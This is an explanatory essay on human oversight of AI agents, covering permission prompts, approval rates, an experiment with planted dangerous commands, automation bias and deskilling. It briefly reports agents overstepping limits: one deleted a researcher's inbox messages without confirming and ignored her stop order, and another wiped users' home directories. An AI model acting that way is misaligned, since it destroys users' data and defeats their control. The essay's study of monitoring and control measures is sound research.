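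Ridership also doesn't show what passengers would pay to have a driver or to avoid one. Measuring that would require the fares and waiting times each passenger saw for both kinds of car. A subscription that Waymo launched in June 2026 gives only a hint, because it is aimed at the company's keenest passengers. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes an invitation-only plan in three cities that offers priority matching, free cancellations and a 10 percent credit on rides. A subscriber who cared only about the credit would have to spend $300 a month to break even, so Waymo evidently expects some passengers to ride that often or to pay for a shorter wait.

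Human drivers still carry nearly all passengers. Uber provides over a million passenger trips an hour worldwide, so it provides as many in less than half an hour as Waymo does in a week. But most of Uber's passengers don't have the option of a robotaxi. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports data from the analytics firm Gridwise on Los Angeles, where passengers do have that option. Ride-hailing drivers there have worked less and earned less since Waymo arrived. Waymo may have taken some of their passengers, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

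### How much it takes to change a choice

For routine customer service, a 15-minute wait seems to be enough to make between a third and a half of people switch from a human to AI. Lorikeet also asked people how long they would stay in a queue for a human. About half would give up within 15 minutes and three quarters within 30, while 16 percent would wait as long as it took. Willingness to use AI support depends heavily on the task. Seventy-one percent would accept it for resetting a password, 42 percent for a question about a medicine's side effects, and 29 percent for disputing a charge.

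In Bambauer and Risch's survey, saving money swayed about twice as many people toward AI as saving time did. But each scenario offered only one size of saving, so the figures don't show how much each extra dollar or minute would matter for the same decision.

Whether people are first assigned to a human or an algorithm can affect their choice as much as price does. In a Brookings summary of their survey, *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Bambauer and Risch report that 58 percent of respondents first assigned to a human stayed with the human, while only 38 percent of those first assigned to an algorithm switched to a human. The assignment was random and gave respondents no information about which was better, yet it shifted the share choosing a human by 20 points. Many people evidently don't prefer a human strongly enough to ask for one, so a company that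 sends every customer to its chatbot first will get more people to use it, even if the chatbot saves them nothing.

In most of these cases, choosing the AI is reasonable. If a customer prefers a human but uses the bot to save 15 minutes, talking to a human about that question is worth less than 15 minutes to her. This doesn't contradict her telling a pollster that she prefers a human, because the pollster didn't mention a wait. If the bot fails, she has lost a few minutes and can still join the queue.

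Choosing AI for convenience is harder to defend when people don't know how often it fails or can't tell when it has. They will notice if a chatbot can't reset a password, but they may not notice if it gives a wrong answer about side effects. They can also accept some risk on behalf of others, as robotaxi passengers do for pedestrians and other drivers. Federal agencies have investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

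Nearly all of these studies made people choose between a human and an AI, and didn't offer an AI whose work a human checks. A customer who lets an AI answer her billing question may still want the company's staff to review the answers it gives people. Schaap and colleagues varied whether the customer could stop the AI's decision, but nobody else could stop it, and she had only one decision to approve.

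## Do people check an AI agent's actions when each check interrupts them?

Programmers who use AI agents often check the agents' actions themselves. The agent waits for their approval before it acts, and each decision interrupts their other work. The companies that sell the agents can record what programmers click, so there is evidence of what people do as well as what they say, though the companies choose which figures to publish.

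### How a permission prompt works

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, works in a loop. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the model chooses a step, such as opening a file, changing one or running a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Before the step runs, the program around the model checks it against a list of rules. Steps that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in manual mode, the agent asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. If the user approves, the computer carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step.

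This was the default until August 2026. New sessions on most individual and team plans now start in "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer decides instead of the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An approval prompt often gives the user little information. In most commercial agents, it shows only the command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains. The user would have to read that file to know what she is approving.

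### Ways around the prompt

Users can avoid prompts by writing allow-rules, which list commands that may run without asking. A narrow rule might cover a program that formats code. A broad one, like the "python" rule that some of OpenAI's staff wrote for Codex, permits almost anything. Users can also click "don't ask again" when a prompt appears, which turns an answer about one command into a standing permission. Or they can start the agent in bypass mode, which switches off all prompts. Anthropic named one setting that does this "dangerously skip permissions", so its users have seen a warning.

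All of these are common. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. It also reported that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules about as broad as the "python" one. These could be percentages of all users, in which case nearly everyone who writes a rule writes one that lets almost everything through, or percentages of rule-writers, in which case about half do. Sixty-two percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

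OpenAI's staff avoided Codex's approval prompts in the same ways, but they have since readily adopted a check that rarely interrupts them. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often when an automated reviewer handles the requests. By April 2026, this mode accounted for most of the text that OpenAI's staff processed with the Codex desktop app. The company may have encouraged them to use it, but this still suggests that many of them objected to the interruptions more than to the check.

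People also avoid prompts more as they use an agent more. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic attributes this to steadily growing trust, but notes that manual approval was the default, which users may take a while to change. A third possible reason is that the heaviest users disliked prompts from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

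*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with the user's review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, with slight overlap, the approval prompt had not made clear what the command would do. These numbers don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because people who use it without losing anything have no damage to report.

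### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users who do get prompts approve nearly all of them. Anthropic put the share at 93 percent in March 2026 and 97 percent in August. It argues that such a high rate suggests many users click by reflex. They may, but the approval rate can't show it. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of prompts, only one point less than someone who approves everything without looking.

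Let q be the share of prompts that are dangerous, d the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous one, and f the share of harmless prompts that she refuses anyway, perhaps because she wants the work done differently. Her approval rate is

1 − q × d − (1 − q) × f

Suppose that q, the share of commands that are dangerous, is 1 percent. A user who approves 97 percent of all commands could be catching every dangerous one and refusing 2 percent of the harmless ones, or catching no dangerous ones and refusing 3 percent of the harmless ones.

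It is plausible that one prompt in 100 is dangerous. OpenAI's automated reviewer blocked about 1 percent of the actions it checked, and Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its reviewer blocks about 4 percent. These rates only approximate the share of dangerous actions, since automated reviewers miss some and block others that are harmless. But if OpenAI's rate applied to Claude Code, users who refuse 3 percent of prompts would be refusing about three times as many as they needed to for safety.

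The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less attentive or Claude may have become better at proposing sensible commands.

A high refusal rate is more informative, because someone who approves by reflex refuses almost nothing. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time, so at least some of them must be reading the plans. Users have more reasons to want a different plan than to object to a routine command, and a plan is easier to judge because it describes in words what the agent intends to do. The gap between 39 percent and 3 percent therefore doesn't measure a difference in attention.

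### The planted command

To measure attention directly, researchers need prompts that they know a careful reviewer would refuse. Anthropic ran such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

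The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often one of the two stopped a command that the other allowed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
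| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check after the automated reviewer. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5 percent.

Testers also did worse as their sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue probably explains some of the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

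Fatigue during the session can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even at the beginning. If they had all stayed that alert, they would have caught 17 percent of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6 percent. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have thought it was their job to judge it.

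In the first section's example, a careful check cost $1. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of errors would prevent an average loss of 68 cents per check, and one who catches 5 percent would prevent 25 cents.

### How far to trust the result

The code wasn't the testers' own, so a deleted folder wouldn't have hurt them. They may also have worried that refusing a prompt would keep them from finishing the task they were paid for. Developers working on their own projects would probably check more carefully. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so the testers may have been more attentive than they would have been alone.

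Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default. It designed the reviewer and ran the study, so the planted commands may well have matched the kinds of danger it had built the reviewer to block. The 89 percent doesn't measure false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic measured false alarms in an earlier test on its staff's ordinary work and found that the reviewer blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions.

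The 13.6 percent figure is still not a good estimate for a careful user. When Anthropic introduced the reviewer, it wrote that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. But to match the reviewer, real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action, some left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and some set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private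 data.

People who decided on every action blocked roughly 60 percent of the seven unwanted ones, going by the totals and differences that Yan reports. The automated reviewer blocked roughly 54 percent, and the difference is small enough to be chance. These people had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so anyone paying attention would soon have learned that the agent needed watching, whereas a programmer who has approved fifty harmless commands in a row has learned to expect harmless ones.

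Participants who set rules in advance blocked only about 40 percent of unwanted actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, people had approved 133 when prompted. Seeing about 11 prompts each instead of 18 didn't make these participants more careful with the ones they saw, although the arrangements differed in other ways too.

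### What developers say they check

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle an agent's approval prompts. Forty-eight percent said they read the prompts carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the study's 18 interviewees complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

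Seventy-seven percent of the practitioners said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That would be a sensible way to save effort, but it is hard to reconcile with the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment, since a clearly dangerous command is the kind they say they look at. The testers may have been unusually careless, and the practitioners may have described their intentions more than their habits. Users also have to notice that a request is dangerous before they can give it more attention, and they can't see that from a quick look at "python3 setup.py".

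Developers who carefully reviewed an AI agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

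One likely reason is that a developer can return to code later to read it, test it or restore the previous version. When an agent sends a file to an outside website, the code doesn't show it, so the developer has to catch it at the prompt or in a record of the agent's actions. Only 20 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents kept or checked such records.

Ignorance of the risks doesn't explain it either. Seventy percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported knowing of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could both expose people to more problems and make them more careless. The sample isn't representative, however. Wu and colleagues discarded almost two thirds of the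 583 responses, mostly because people had answered too fast to be credible.

### Deciding what deserves attention

People don't need to read every command closely if they read the right ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without really evaluating it. The interviewees described checking more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One wouldn't use AI output directly for high-value work, but accepted it readily when little depended on it. Another checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. A third scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

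This is close to the rule in the first section. The stakes are the possible loss, time is what the check uses up, and confidence is a guess at how likely an error is. Some interviewees applied the rule knowingly, and one blamed their lapses on a lack of discipline, not of awareness. Others only noticed that they had stopped checking when something went wrong. One recalled suddenly paying attention again when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

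The rule works only if people guess the chance of an error reasonably well, so Dissanayake and colleagues then tested whether they do. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct for two of the functions. For another two it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and for the remaining two it contained a "silent" error that the checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

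They fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39 percent. Most of those who handed in faulty code did not realize anything was wrong. In 34 of the 43 such cases with a valid rating, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. People who check more carefully only when they feel unsure would not have done so in most of these cases.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. Their checking produced evidence that could have revealed the error in only 35 cases, and they misread it in 5 of those. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the error as on those where they missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

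Feedback seems to have helped participants fix silent errors. After the first three functions, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28 percent to 51 percent. Practice may explain part of the improvement. An obvious failure may also have made them briefly more alert. They fixed half of the silent errors that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. Those 11 cases involve just six people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

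The experiment involved code rather than permission prompts, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. The errors also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75 percent of them in one task and 8 percent in another, so the overall 39 percent depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. But users of permission prompts get even less feedback than these participants did, because the work usually continues normally after they approve a risky command.

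### Given up, or moved elsewhere?

Anthropic's February study gives a more favourable account of experienced users, who approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it.) Anthropic concludes that users switch from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed, so they aren't necessarily abandoning oversight.

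Developers describe themselves similarly. Fifty-seven percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents say they watch the agent's output and intervene when necessary. Sixty-nine percent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52 percent say they check the result afterwards. The many rejected plans are also consistent with this, since a user who has settled the plan has less reason to supervise each step.

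The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* objects that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. Like the high approval rate, this is weak evidence of whether users are checking. If most turns go well, an attentive user will rarely interrupt, and the data don't show when someone watches and finds nothing wrong.

The two trends come from separate averages, so they don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. More interruptions also don't necessarily mean closer watching, because users who no longer get prompts have to interrupt to stop a command they would once have refused at the prompt. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

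In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34 percent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

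Watching an agent gives the user several minutes to notice that it is heading in the wrong direction, but it is a poor way to catch a dangerous command, which can finish in a second. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Approving the plan wouldn't necessarily help either, because the temporary folder that led GPT-5.6 to wipe users' home directories would have looked just as harmless in a plan.

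Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give an agent more freedom make up for it with other precautions. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, in 48 of 77 comparisons. In 110 further comparisons, autonomy had no significant relation to the use of safeguards such as restricting what the agent can reach. These are self-reports from a single survey, but they are a more direct test than Anthropic's averages of whether users are moving their oversight elsewhere.

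Anthropic's data on other companies' agents also suggest that people supervise agents less on complex tasks, where there is more to supervise. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

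The evidence best fits the view that users still check whether the agent is doing what they asked, but many have largely stopped checking whether each command is safe. They follow the task by reviewing plans, interrupting the agent and looking at the result. Not checking the safety of each command is reasonable for most commands, since Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent of the agents' actions to be irreversible. For those actions, though, an interruption may come too late.

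Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. But developers don't seem to review high-stakes work more closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

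## Why do people who mean to check stop noticing errors?

Engineers knew that people supervise machines badly long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft whose designers had automated most of the work because they thought human operators unreliable. Operators were left with what the designers couldn't automate, which usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

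An operator who no longer runs the plant gets out of practice and loses track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called on to rescue an automated plant may have to act at once, and she will probably need more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. Monitoring the computer is no easier. If the company installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator, she is in a poor position to judge whether those decisions are right.

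A programmer supervising an AI agent can make it wait, but she may still miss its errors for several reasons. She may accept its suggestion instead of checking it herself, which is automation bias. She may check, but start from its answer and adjust too little from it, which is anchoring. Her attention may fade because errors are rare. Or she may look carefully but lack the skill to recognise the error.

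### Accepting the machine's answer

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 46 percent. The result doesn't show whether the radiologists skipped the checking (automation bias) or looked at the scan and saw what the suggestion had led them to expect (anchoring).

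Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also measured how well people do without any suggestion. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

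People working alone solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71 percent when it was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from deliberately handing a task to a tool such as a calculator.

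The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. A participant who worked through a puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. The drop from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure, and it is still a large effect. The chatbot's errors led people to solve about 14 fewer puzzles in every 100, or about 27 fewer in every 100 for which they consulted the chatbot, if its errors affected only those.

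Relying on the chatbot was reasonable overall. Although it was wrong about half the time, people who had it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles on average, more than those working alone. On these figures, a chatbot that was right only 36 percent of the time would have left people no worse off, if they had used it the same way.

The chatbot's effect on participants' confidence is more worrying. Those who used it were on average 77 percent confident in their answers, compared with 65 percent for those who didn't, and confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. People who check more closely when they feel unsure will therefore check less when they use AI, even if the AI is often wrong.

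Time pressure doesn't fully explain why people defer to AI. In a second experiment with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut correct answers from 52 to 39 percent among people with access to the chatbot. But they followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72 percent) as without it (75 percent).

### Looking only where the agent looks

An agent influences what its user looks at as well as what she concludes. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this using websites with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate visitors, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on eight others by watching recordings, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

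People mostly did better when supervising, avoiding the manipulation 85 percent of the time on average across the 16 tasks, compared with 72 percent when working alone. Tang and colleagues write that people did better in 14 tasks when supervising, but their figures show an improvement in 10, a tie at 100 percent in four and a worse result in two. The ticked box fooled two thirds of the people who worked alone and a fifth of those who supervised. Some of the improvement may be due to Operator, which Tang and colleagues chose because it had avoided more manipulation than the other agents they tested.

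The supervisors often avoided a trap without noticing it. Many stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Otherwise they tended to accept what it did, and several looked only at the product or browser tab it had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." People reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of the tasks they supervised and 59 percent of those they did themselves, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

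These participants had nothing to lose by stopping the agent, since they were watching a recording and didn't need the purchase. A real customer who wants her order to arrive will tolerate more before stopping it. But participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it, for instance before placing an order. They did better than users of coding agents, possibly because Operator asked rarely and about things anyone can understand.

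### When errors are rare

Bainbridge cites 1950 research by the psychologist Norman Mackworth to argue that even highly motivated people can keep watching for only about half an hour when very little happens on a display. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and an operator won't closely watch a system that has worked well for a long time. Companies tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A user can likewise click "approve" without noticing what she has approved.

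The half-hour limit may not apply to people checking AI agents. Mackworth's subjects had almost nothing to do, whereas users of a coding agent must answer a steady stream of prompts. Testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the planted commands from the start, so their expectation that commands are harmless may have mattered more than tiredness.

If attention depends on how often errors occur, d in the first section's rule (the chance that the reviewer catches an error) isn't independent of p (the chance that there is one). The share of actions with an error that nobody catches is

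p × (1 − d)

Suppose an agent errs once in 200 actions and its reviewer catches half of the errors, so one action in 400 goes wrong unnoticed. If the agent improves to one error in 2,000 actions and the reviewer, who now rarely sees one, catches only a tenth of them, about one action in 2,200 goes wrong unnoticed. The rate of unnoticed errors has fallen more than fivefold, even though the reviewer has become much worse at catching them. Any agent that errs less than half as often as the old one would leave fewer errors unnoticed even if the reviewer caught none.

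This result is reassuring only if the errors are no more harmful than before and nobody relies on the reviewer. The errors will probably be more harmful if people give the better agent more access. And a company that believes the reviewer still catches half of all errors may give the agent work that it would never trust to an unsupervised machine.

### Losing a skill, or never learning it

Bainbridge wrote that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and that people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. The best-known evidence that this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined records of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. Doctors found at least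 one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

The study can't establish that the doctors' skill fell by a fifth in three months, though such a fall would be alarming. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, and anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. For example, the patients may have differed. The centres also performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. A firmer test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then compare how both groups perform without it.

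*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized experiment on learning a skill, not losing one. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

In Shen and Tamkin's study, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, and the time it saved was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes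 them as mostly junior.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much participants would remember a month later.

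*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 people who practise competitive programming online, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even though one has used it to learn and the other to avoid learning. An employer could easily miss this difference. Yao's results are consistent with the view that in-person contests without AI reveal it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole economy. Companies' usage data show people using skills, but not whether they are acquiring new ones, and experiments that measure learning are too small to show what is happening at scale. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding skills widely, and neither Budzyń's study nor Shen and Tamkin's could support such a claim.

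### Does overseeing an agent weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these causes into one argument, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They say somebody must watch an agent while it works, because developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance and the finished result may hide what the agent did along the way. But the user is also trying to get her own work done, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. So she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The less closely she follows the work, the less she understands it, and the harder it becomes for her to step in.

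The last step of the argument is that careless approval also makes the agents themselves worse. Developers commonly train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions, including their approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. The next version of the agent would then encourage even less checking, although nobody intended it to.

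The evidence for these steps is uneven. Several experiments show directly that people accept wrong answers from AI and miss dangerous commands from agents. The claim that long use reduces an agent user's skill is based on related cases: plant operators, the disputed colonoscopy study, and programmers who spent half an hour with a chatbot. None of these studies followed people who had supervised agents for months and then tested them without one. The evidence for limits on human vigilance comes from older research on watching displays. The training loop is a hypothesis that Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". They support it with research in which users preferred chatbots that agreed with them and trusted those chatbots more. This makes the loop plausible but doesn't show that it has happened with agents.

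The slogan is also wrong about why skills decline. Most of Shen and Tamkin's low scorers had let the AI do the work rather than overseeing it too much, and the two people who questioned it closely about its code did best. A user who reads an agent's code carefully is practising the skill she needs. Her skill is more likely to suffer if she approves the code without reading it. Careful reading then becomes harder, which gives her another reason to skip it.

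Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The lack of feedback may matter more than either of these differences, since users often don't find out that an agent was wrong.

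### What might keep people alert

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for everyone else. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the effects of money and feedback. An employer could pay reviewers for accuracy, but could give them immediate feedback only if someone already knew the answer.

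Accountability seems to help if people feel accountable for the checking itself. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in a flight simulator whose automated systems sometimes gave false information. Telling pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, though they may just have been more conscientious. In a later experiment with students, the same researchers reduced automation bias by holding people accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. A reviewer whose manager mostly counts how many items she gets through has the opposite incentive. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping volume targets and giving the review to somebody who doesn't benefit when the output passes. A person supervising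 her own agent can't follow the second recommendation, because she is the one who wants the job finished.

Another remedy is to make people record their own decision before they see the AI's, which should prevent anchoring. But they then have to do the whole task themselves, which removes most of the time saved by using the AI. A radiologist can read every scan before looking at the AI's suggestion, but a programmer can't write a whole program just to compare it with the agent's. She could instead note beforehand which files the agent ought to change, then check whether it changed any others.

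Planted errors let an employer measure attention as well as encourage it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training. Reviewers who know that errors are coming also have a reason to keep looking. The measurement is slow, however. At one planted error per 100 prompts, a reviewer would see only 20 in 2,000 prompts, and if she caught 10 of them, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 72 percent. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. An employer can avoid some of this problem by revealing each planted error afterwards, so that reviewers don't blame the agent for it.

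Employers can also watch for reviewers who spend less and less time on each review while approving as much as ever. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows her employer is timing her can wait a few seconds before approving, without checking any more carefully.

Breaks and rotation are easier to arrange, but they address only tiredness, which wasn't the main problem for Anthropic's testers. Rotation could do more if it included periods without AI, which would keep skills in use. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A company that bought the system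 to save on labour may be reluctant to pay for that training.

### Why people resist the remedies

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ways of presenting an AI's advice about which ingredients to replace in a meal to cut carbohydrates. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

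They had understandable reasons. A design that forces people to think takes effort every time but helps only when the AI is wrong, and even then they may not realise it helped. They also can't feel their attention slipping. Shaw and Nave's participants felt more confident with the chatbot than without it, so a feature that slowed them down would probably have seemed unnecessary.

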